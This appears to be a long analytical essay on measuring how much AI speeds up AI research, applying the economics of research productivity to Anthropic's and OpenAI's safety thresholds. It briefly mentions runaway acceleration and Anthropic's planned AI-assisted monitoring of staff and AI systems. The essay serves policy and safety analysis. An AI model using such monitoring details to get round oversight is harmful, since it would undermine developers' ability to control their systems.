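# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: lessons from the economics of research productivity

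## What an AI developer wants to know about its own research

Research productivity is the pace of progress in a field divided by the research effort that produced it. Economists have measured it for decades, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI developers now need a similar measure for their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI use their existing models to help build the next ones, and both have written safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Applying those policies requires measuring how fast the research is moving and estimating how fast it would have moved without AI's help.

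*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop of researchers, company staff and policy experts, gives two reasons to care about the speed of AI research. As AI systems take over parts of the research, people understand less of what goes on inside the laboratory. Faster progress also leaves everyone, including researchers and governments, less time to notice a dangerous capability and react. The participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was, and some expected AI progress to level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. That is a good reason to write down the assumptions before looking at any figures.

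### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second, which calls for measurement, is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that two years of progress happen in one.

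By Anthropic's definition, the pace of AI progress has doubled when one year brings what would take two years at the baseline rate. The company has to "observe or expect" that pace in the aggregate capabilities of AI. The new pace has to be double both of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration has to seem likely if the trend continues.

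The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling and AI's part in it is plausible. So a developer may have met the threshold even if it cannot say how much of the speedup came from AI.

Because gains in AI multiply, "double" the pace of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a developer needs only a third of the computation to reach the same level of capability. Together, these make a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the pace a single year brings about an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. The developer also has to choose a scale for "capabilities", which could be an index of many benchmark scores or the length of task that a model can complete.

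Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI-development activity, use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems, and systematically assess its models' behaviour. It also plans to publish the results, subject to review by at least one outside expert. It recommends considerably more for the industry, but says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

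OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these definitions may have changed.

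### From an idea to a trained model

AI research starts with someone choosing an idea, such as a change to the training data or learning algorithm that might produce a better model from the same computing power. They write code to test it and launch trial runs, usually on models much smaller than the one the company plans to release. People monitor the runs and fix crashes and bugs. Then they read the results, which are often ambiguous, and decide whether to drop the idea, change it or try it at a larger scale. The ideas they keep go into the final training run. The computing power for trial runs is called experimental compute, and the final run needs a separate supply.

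Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and repair the code, keep experiments running, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and there is no widely accepted picture of what AI research consists of. Toner and colleagues cite a breakdown into six kinds of work, but it comes from a single small study.

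In mid-2025, AI helped most with the engineering side of research. A successful machine-learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Both accounts are about particular tasks, and the first is limited to well-chosen ones. Research as a whole may speed up less, because a laboratory that gets much faster at one stage can still be held up at the next.

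### The idea production function

Economists combine all of these stages into one equation, the idea production function. It relates the growth of knowledge to how much research effort goes in and how much people have already discovered.

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is the research input. The exponent λ (lambda) is the returns to adding research effort at a given time, and β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

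This model goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper's equation gives the absolute flow of new ideas, with human labour as the input. Dividing that equation by A, and letting R stand for research input of every kind, gives the form above. The paper measures A, the "stock of ideas", by algorithmic efficiency. By its figures, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. On this measure, A therefore rose 700-fold, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

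The exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more research input raises the growth rate by 0.5%, λ is 0.5. Economists usually expect λ to be below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5, doubling the research input multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4 (the square root of two), and doubling the growth rate takes four times the input.

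The exponent β determines how much the growth rate falls as A rises, for the same research input. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. With λ still at 0.5, a laboratory would have to quadruple its research input at every doubling to keep A growing at a steady rate. These values are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in traditional industries has required ever more research effort.

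The equation also helps to explain why Anthropic's policy warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress. In the policy's illustrative figures, doubling the pace means going from a 9-fold to an 81-fold annual gain. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times the old pace. With λ at 0.5, this takes nine times the research input, and more once β takes effect, so doubling each researcher's productivity would fall far short.

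An effect in the other direction is the reason people talk about runaway acceleration. When AI does research, R depends partly on A, because better algorithms give more capable models, which add to the research input. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency by the elasticity of new ideas with respect to capabilities. In the notation used here, acceleration sustains itself, with staff and computing power held fixed, if the product is greater than β. Suppose β is 0.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 1% more capable, which raises the flow of new ideas by 0.3%. The product is 0.3, so growth gradually slows. If the flow of new ideas rose by 0.6% instead, the product would be 0.6 and acceleration would sustain itself.

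This is close to the final condition in Anthropic's threshold, that continuing the trend should seem likely to bring greater acceleration. A doubled pace alone does not establish that condition, because the research input could jump once, when a good coding model arrives, and the gain could then fade as ideas get harder to find.

AI companies hold most of the data needed to fill in the equation. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows within laboratories; how research spending is divided among people, data, experimental compute and running AI models; and direct measures of what the models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

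### Four claims that sound alike

People who argue about whether AI is speeding up AI research may have any of four claims in mind:

- AI does much of the work.
- People get more done.
- Research is faster.
- Research is faster because of AI.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A hypothetical laboratory shows why. It has 100 researchers, who each prepare one experiment a week. Its computers can handle 100 trial runs a week, and its algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

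The laboratory adopts a coding model, which soon writes 90% of the code. Previously, each researcher spent four days a week writing code and one day checking it. Now writing takes half a day and checking takes four and a half days, because mistakes are harder to find in code the researcher did not write. Although AI does much of the work, each researcher still prepares one experiment a week.

A better model arrives and the checking falls to two days. Each researcher now prepares two experiments a week, so people really are getting more done. But the laboratory has 200 experiments waiting and room for 100, and efficiency still triples every year. (The researchers could run only the most promising 100, and if they were good at picking winners this would help. Suppose that they are not.)

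Then the laboratory buys more computers and uses them to run the same number of experiments at a larger scale. Small trial runs had often been a poor guide to what would work in the final model, and the larger runs are much more reliable. Efficiency now rises ninefold a year, which is double the old pace. This speedup comes from the larger runs, not from the coding model that writes nearly all the laboratory's code. If the laboratory switched that model off, the pace would stay the same, because its researchers would go back to preparing 100 experiments a week, which is as many as the computers can run.

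If the laboratory had instead spent the money on computing capacity for 200 runs a week, AI would have made a difference, because the researchers could not have used all that capacity without AI. Even then, it would be hard to divide the credit between the computers and the coding model, because neither would have added any runs without the other.

Readers of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy could not tell whether its threshold meant twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that the threshold meant progress in capabilities. OpenAI's "High" level, at least in its 2025 wording, is mostly about people getting more done, while the time test in its "Critical" level is about the pace of research.

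Anthropic has also reported a real case of faster progress without AI as the cause. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, the company described gains above its earlier trend and attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR asked first whether capabilities were growing faster, and then how much of the change was due to AI.

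## Research productivity and why economists find it falling

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The four economists start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

The growth rate can be that of a whole economy or of something narrower, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The number of effective researchers measures the research effort behind that growth. The identity is true by definition, but it leaves open whether research productivity stays constant over time. In many growth models it does, so a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption in several industries, in individual firms and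 in the US economy as a whole, and found that it failed almost everywhere.

In the idea production function, the constant-productivity models set λ to 1 and β to 0. Bloom and colleagues keep λ at 1 but let β be positive, so research productivity falls as the stock of ideas grows.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues set out the calculation in detail in the 2017 working-paper version of the study.

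"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of chip research by the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip. Doubling every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year (ln 2 divided by 2), which means the number rises by about 41% from one year to the next. The paper treats this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

To measure the input, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers, including some that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild. They divide the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire, a step that gets harder when some of the researchers are machines. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

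Finally, they divide growth by effort. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity was 35 in 1971 and 35/18, or about 1.9, in 2014. It fell by a factor of 18, an average of 6.8% a year, so it halved about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues find that productivity falls by a factor of 8 when they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, by a factor of 26 with a broader measure, and by a factor of 347 with Intel's research alone. The Intel figure is so large mostly because the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that this is a general problem in new fields, where a narrow measure of effort starts from a low base and so grows much faster than a broad one. An AI company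 that compared its progress with its own headcount would have the same problem, since it also benefits from research done elsewhere.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Research productivity also falls in most of the other cases. The last column of the table below gives the β that fits each case if λ is 1. The medical cases have no β because their output is not a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
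|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | – |
| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

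For the economy as a whole, research output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or declining. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

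Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at about 1.5% a year. Research aimed at better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Cotton is the exception in the table, since research effort, including work on pests and weeds, rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity went up.

One measure of research productivity in medicine is years of life saved per published clinical trial. For cancer, this fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which Bloom and colleagues take as a sign that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. AI research is young enough that the same could be true of it.

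Computer chips have both the fastest growth in output and the lowest positive β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. With λ at 1 and steady growth, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of output. That is about 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and above 3 for the economy as a whole. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only slightly harder, but the effect accumulated over more than 20 doublings. Research productivity can therefore fall rapidly because companies are greatly increasing their research effort and getting large gains in output from it, so a rapid fall doesn't mean that a field is close to running out of ideas.

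These cases are not a random sample of research. Bloom and colleagues left out fields where they could not match the research to the output. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up.

### Objections

The result depends on measuring proportional gains. By that standard, doubling the number of transistors on a chip was the same achievement in 2014 as in 1971, although it meant adding far more transistors. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why this should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, research productivity for chips rose. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count, and the number of transistors added each year, by about three million. Since research effort rose 18-fold,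 each unit of effort added over 160,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they defined an idea for convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They defend the definition by arguing that exponential growth, in living standards for example, is what matters economically. The definition also makes less difference outside computing. Corn yields only about doubled while research effort rose at least fivefold, so an extra bushel per acre takes more research too. The medical measures already count absolute gains, and most of them still show research productivity falling.

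The choice of measure matters about as much for AI as for chips, because algorithmic efficiency has also grown by a large factor. Anthropic's threshold is about proportional gains, so the economists' measure is the relevant one there.

Another objection is that the average researcher has become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Researchers' share of the labour force tripled over that period, mainly because many more people went to college. If the most able people were already doing research, the newcomers would have lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who were close to choosing other work were less able than the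 average researcher.

If they are right, part of the fall in research productivity is temporary and will end once the share of researchers stops rising. Their estimate of long-run economic growth is 1.85 times what it would be if the whole decline came from ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. However, they convert spending into researchers using the average earnings of college graduates, and they acknowledge that this average may itself reflect less able graduates over time. Their results are similar when they use GDP per person instead.

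I would not expect selection to explain the whole decline. A 49% fall in ability is a factor of about two, whereas Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. (The comparison is rough, because the two papers measure research effort differently.)

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, raise a more basic objection. Economic growth depends on how many ideas people find and how much growth each idea brings, so slow growth is not direct evidence that ideas are scarce. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all US firms with employees and studied the two factors separately. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. The increase in a firm's patents associated with a 1% increase in its research spending almost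 doubled, from 0.26% to 0.48%. Measures that give more weight to important patents also rose.

The result depends heavily on which firms are sampled. Patents per research dollar did fall among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies used. But listed firms account for a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12%. Fort and colleagues also found that firms with faster growth in patents had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link had not weakened. The decline was in the growth left over after accounting for patents. Changes in regulation or competition could be responsible, or firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas.

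Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes the abstract of another Census-based study, which reaches a compatible conclusion for manufacturing. Between 1976 and 2018, the returns to research spending rose sharply, but the results of research also became obsolete faster. A firm can therefore find more improvements than before and still grow no faster, because rivals soon surpass each improvement.

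These findings seriously weaken the argument that slow economic growth means ideas are scarce. They weaken the Moore's law case much less, because its output is a direct technical measure that doesn't depend on sales. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues point out, and the others may matter more and may have become harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues question whether the data can support any conclusion about the US economy. They refitted the data with a statistical model that estimates λ instead of assuming it is 1. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity growth (p = 0.13). Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about as much as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. I think almost everyone should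 believe that more research led to more growth, but that belief relies on other evidence. The same problem will come up for AI, where spending, staff, computing power and capabilities have all been rising together.

### Steady progress from rising effort

Chip density followed a steady trend for decades while research effort rose 18-fold. The trend alone doesn't show whether the additional researchers contributed anything, but the idea production function gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without them.

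Suppose research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2. Under the equation, A^0.2 then rises by the same amount every year, from 1 in 1971 to 1 + 0.2 × 0.347 × 43, or about 4, in 2014. Transistor count therefore grows by a factor of 4^5, or about a thousand, instead of three million. Growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%, and the chips of 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in 1991.

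Similarly, if ideas are getting harder to find at an AI laboratory and AI supplies the extra effort needed to keep up, algorithmic efficiency will keep tripling every year. A steady trend therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. It doesn't show that the contribution is large, though, because laboratories have also been hiring people and buying computers, which could account for the extra effort.

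This case would not count as a doubling under Anthropic's threshold. If the pace would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it where it was, the laboratory is moving at twice the pace it would have had without AI, which satisfies one of the policy's two comparisons. But it also has to move at twice the fastest pace it had reached without significant help from AI, and it is only matching that pace. Excluding the case makes sense if the concern is how much time people have to react, but less sense if the concern is how much of the research people still understand, since AI could be doing a large and growing share of the work.

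### How long a faster pace lasts

Falling research productivity also affects what happens after a sudden improvement. For example, a laboratory might have λ and β both equal to 1, with research input and algorithmic efficiency both tripling every year. At the start of one year, a new AI system permanently doubles the laboratory's research input, on top of the usual tripling.

With these values, the amount added to A at any time is proportional to research input. If A starts at 1, a normal first year takes it from 1 to 3 (adding 2), and a normal second year takes it from 3 to 9 (adding 6). Doubling the research input doubles what each year adds:

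- In the first year A rises by 4, from 1 to 5. At the normal pace, a fivefold gain would take ln 5 / ln 3 = 1.46 years.
- In the second year A rises by 12, from 5 to 17. This is a 3.4-fold gain, worth 1.11 years of normal progress.
- In the third year A rises by 36, from 17 to 53, which is worth 1.04 years.

After that the pace is almost back to normal, even though the laboratory still has twice the research input it would otherwise have had. Its algorithmic efficiency ends up at twice what it would have been, so its lead over its old schedule grows to about seven and a half months and no further.

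So in this example, a 2x uplift never compresses two years of progress into one, even if it applies to every part of the research. The pace doubles when the new system arrives but starts to fall immediately. It averages 1.78 times normal over the first three months and 1.46 times over the first year. A company that measured the pace for one quarter and assumed it would continue would overestimate the year's progress by about 22%.

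Making two years of progress in the first year would take a fourfold uplift, which would bring A to 9. With the same uplift, the second year would bring only 1.18 years of progress. To keep the pace doubled, the uplift would have to triple every year, from 2x at the start to 6x after one year and 18x after two. A one-time rise in research input brings future progress forward by a fixed amount of time. For the pace to stay higher, research input has to keep growing faster than it used to, which could happen if each generation of AI adds enough to the research on the next.

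Other values of λ and β change how large the lead is and how quickly it arrives. If efficiency triples in a normal year, and research input doubles at time zero on top of its normal growth, then after t years

A^β = 1 + 2^λ × (3^(βt) − 1)

The table shows the formula's results for several pairs of values. In the last row, β is 0, so productivity stays constant and the doubled pace continues.

| λ | β | Years of progress in first year | Years of progress in second year | Eventual lead, in years |
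|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.2 (as for chips) | 1.82 | 1.57 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | no limit |

The eventual lead depends only on the ratio λ/β. The first two rows have the same ratio and therefore the same eventual lead, but the lead builds more slowly in the second. With the value of β that fits computer chips, the boost lasts much longer, and the pace is still more than one and a half times normal in the second year. As long as λ is no greater than 1 and β is above zero, doubling the input brings less than two years' worth of normal progress in the first year. If λ were well above 1, so that researchers made one another more productive, doubling the input could bring more than that.

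### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r, the ratio λ/β, for several kinds of software. In a field that has grown steadily for a long time, r also equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research input.

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation later versions needed to play equally well, and its research input by how many tests contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. With 255 observations, they estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. Research input had a statistically significant effect on progress (p = 0.004), unlike in the US economy. They still call the evidence weak, because contributors may run more tests when the program is already improving quickly, which would make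 the test count partly a result of progress.

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input can give a very inaccurate result. The chess engine Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its research input by 23%, so this shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The shortcut is reliable when both series have grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for instance, when it began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

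For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the average rate of progress. They measured research input by the number of people publishing in each field and combined these figures with a very broad initial range of guesses about λ and β.

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
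| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges are wide, and they would be wider if they allowed for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that author counts measure research input poorly. The second possibility is serious for AI because author counts leave out the computing power available for experiments, which grew over the same years. If larger experiments produced some of the progress, these estimates attribute it to researchers instead.

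Computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, are the closest of these fields to current AI research. For the laboratory whose efficiency triples every year, the computer-vision range means that doubling research input would eventually put it 6 to 18 months ahead. It is even less certain how quickly the laboratory would gain that lead, because the speed depends on λ and β separately, and the 90% range for β in computer vision runs from 0.2 to 4.1.

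When research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so more years of smooth growth would do little to pin down either number. A sudden change in research input is more informative, because the size of the initial jump in the pace of progress depends on λ and how quickly the jump fades depends on β. If an AI company adopts a much better research assistant and records its research input and algorithmic efficiency before and after, it could learn more about both numbers than from years of steady growth.

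## Output: telling research results from research activity

Chip density, crop yields and the strength of a chess program all measure what a technology can do. AI companies have more often published figures on how much work their staff and models do, which are easy to mistake for measures of research output. Economists have compared activity with output in ordinary software development, and found that the amount of code can rise more than tenfold while the number of finished products rises by less than a third.

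### Three levels of output

Research produces output at three levels:

- Activity is the work itself, such as writing code and running experiments.
- An intermediate result is a finding that might improve a model, such as a training method that beats the old one in small trial runs.
- A final result is a model that is more capable, or that reaches the same capability at lower cost.

Anthropic's threshold is about final results. A project can do very well at one level of output and still add nothing at the next. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described an example. The company gave a group of agents running on its Claude models an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers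 reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They produced a lot of activity and an impressive intermediate result, but it was not yet a final result because it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Economists face a similar problem when they measure a whole economy's output. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $5. Total sales are $8, but people end up with $5 worth of bread. National accounts therefore count value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. In this example, that is $1 + $1 + $3 = $5. If the miller splits into two companies and one sells to the other, total sales go up but value added stays the same.

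Adding up lines of code, experiments, methods and model improvements would count the same work several times, just as adding up wheat, flour and bread does. A laboratory could also raise the total by splitting each experiment into ten smaller ones. Nobody can calculate value added for each stage of AI research, because a half-tested training method has no market price, but it is still possible to count the final result once and subtract the cost of what went into it. Failed experiments get credit under this rule if they stop a laboratory from wasting computing power on a bad idea, because the saving appears in a better or cheaper model.

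### What happened to patent counts

Economists have long used counts of patents, a form of research activity, to measure research output. There were no general statistics on research spending before the late 1950s, but governments had been counting patents for much longer. A patent also looks like a reasonable unit of invention, since an examiner has checked that the idea is new and the inventor thought it was worth applying for. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) reviews what economists had learned from these counts.

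Jacob Schmookler, who did much of the early work, hoped that patents would explain why the US economy was becoming more efficient. He found little correlation between patents and efficiency growth. He kept using patents, but came to treat them as a measure of inventive activity, which is closer to an input than an output.

Griliches uses a simple model to show what a patent count can reveal:

K = R + u

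P = aK + v

Here K is the valuable knowledge that a firm adds, which nobody can observe directly, R is its research spending, and P is its number of patents. The term u covers luck and anything else that makes research go better or worse than spending would suggest, and v covers everything besides knowledge that affects patenting. Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + v. Patents can therefore follow spending closely while containing very little information about u, which is what someone measuring research productivity wants to know. If v varies much more than u, research spending is a better guide to new knowledge than the patent count is.

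Research spending accounts for about 90% of the variation in patents across firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a single firm over time. Griliches concludes that patents are good for comparing how much inventive work different firms do, but poor for detecting short-run changes in what the work produces. This is a problem for using a similar count for AI, because an AI developer that wants to know whether its research has sped up has to compare itself with its own past.

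The number of patents granted in the United States peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the decade. Griliches traced nearly all of the fall to the Patent Office, though some people had taken the fall as evidence that technological opportunities were running out. Applications had declined very little, but the office had fewer examiners, and in 1979 it had no budget for printing the patents it had approved. Between 1925 and 1987, a 1% change in the number of examiners was associated with a roughly 1% change in patents granted.

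Patents per research dollar also fell over a much longer period. Griliches thinks this mostly reflects a change in what a patent represents, although he does not consider the question settled. As wages rose, so did the cost of the time that an application takes, which gave firms a reason to stop patenting minor inventions. The propensity to patent, meaning the share of inventions that people bother to patent, can change in this way without any change in invention. In Germany and the United Kingdom, patents per scientist fell sharply between 1965 and 1975, but the estimated value of patent rights per scientist hardly changed. (The same caution applies to the rise in patents per research dollar that Fort and colleagues found after 1977, although their measures that favour important patents rose too.)

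The number of patents can change a lot while their total value stays almost the same, because a few patents are worth far more than the rest. Griliches cites one estimate that 5% to 10% of patents account for half the value of all patent rights. This is one reason economists began to weight patents by how often later patents cite them.

The cost of writing code has fallen. Suppose a team could make 111 changes to its software: one worth $10,000, ten worth $1,000 each and a hundred worth $100 each. If each change costs $500 to write, the team makes only the 11 worth more than that, spending $5,500 for $20,000 of value. If a coding model then cuts the cost to $50, the team makes all 111 changes, spending $5,550 for $30,000 of value. The team spends almost the same amount and makes about ten times as many changes, but gets only one and a half times the value.

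The numbers are invented, but the changes that become worth making only when code is easy to produce will usually be the less valuable ones. The exception is valuable projects that used to be too big to attempt. If easier coding makes many of them possible, value could rise much more than in this example.

### Anthropic's code figures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

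The 80% is a share of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because people did not write all the remaining lines by hand. For measuring research, the more important limitation is that the 80% excludes experimental code, which researchers need for their trial runs.

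The other prominent figure is that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead, which matters because output had already started to climb in 2025. If engineers had merged 100 lines a day from 2021 through 2024 and 200 in 2025, then 800 lines a day would be 8 times the 2024 level but only 6.7 times the 2021–2025 average.

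Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It still treats the increase as a sign of acceleration, and says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

We can also roughly check the two figures against each other. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than they used to. More likely, Claude or another program wrote much of the remainder, which supports Anthropic's view that the 80% is too low.

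Some of the extra code was for projects that nobody would otherwise have done because they were too big. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fall in errors is much better evidence of the project's value than the number of fixes, though it measures the reliability of a service for customers rather than the capability of a model.

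Anthropic has also published a test that comes closer to measuring an intermediate result. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

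### Following the code downstream

Two large studies have compared how much code people write using AI with what happens to that code afterward. Neither is about AI research, but both measure things for which Anthropic has not published figures.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

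Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. On the company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes months when an engineer produced nothing, output rose by a factor of 2.31. But some of this growth could have come from other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change. Their main estimate is that using AI increased a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

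Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods estimate average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

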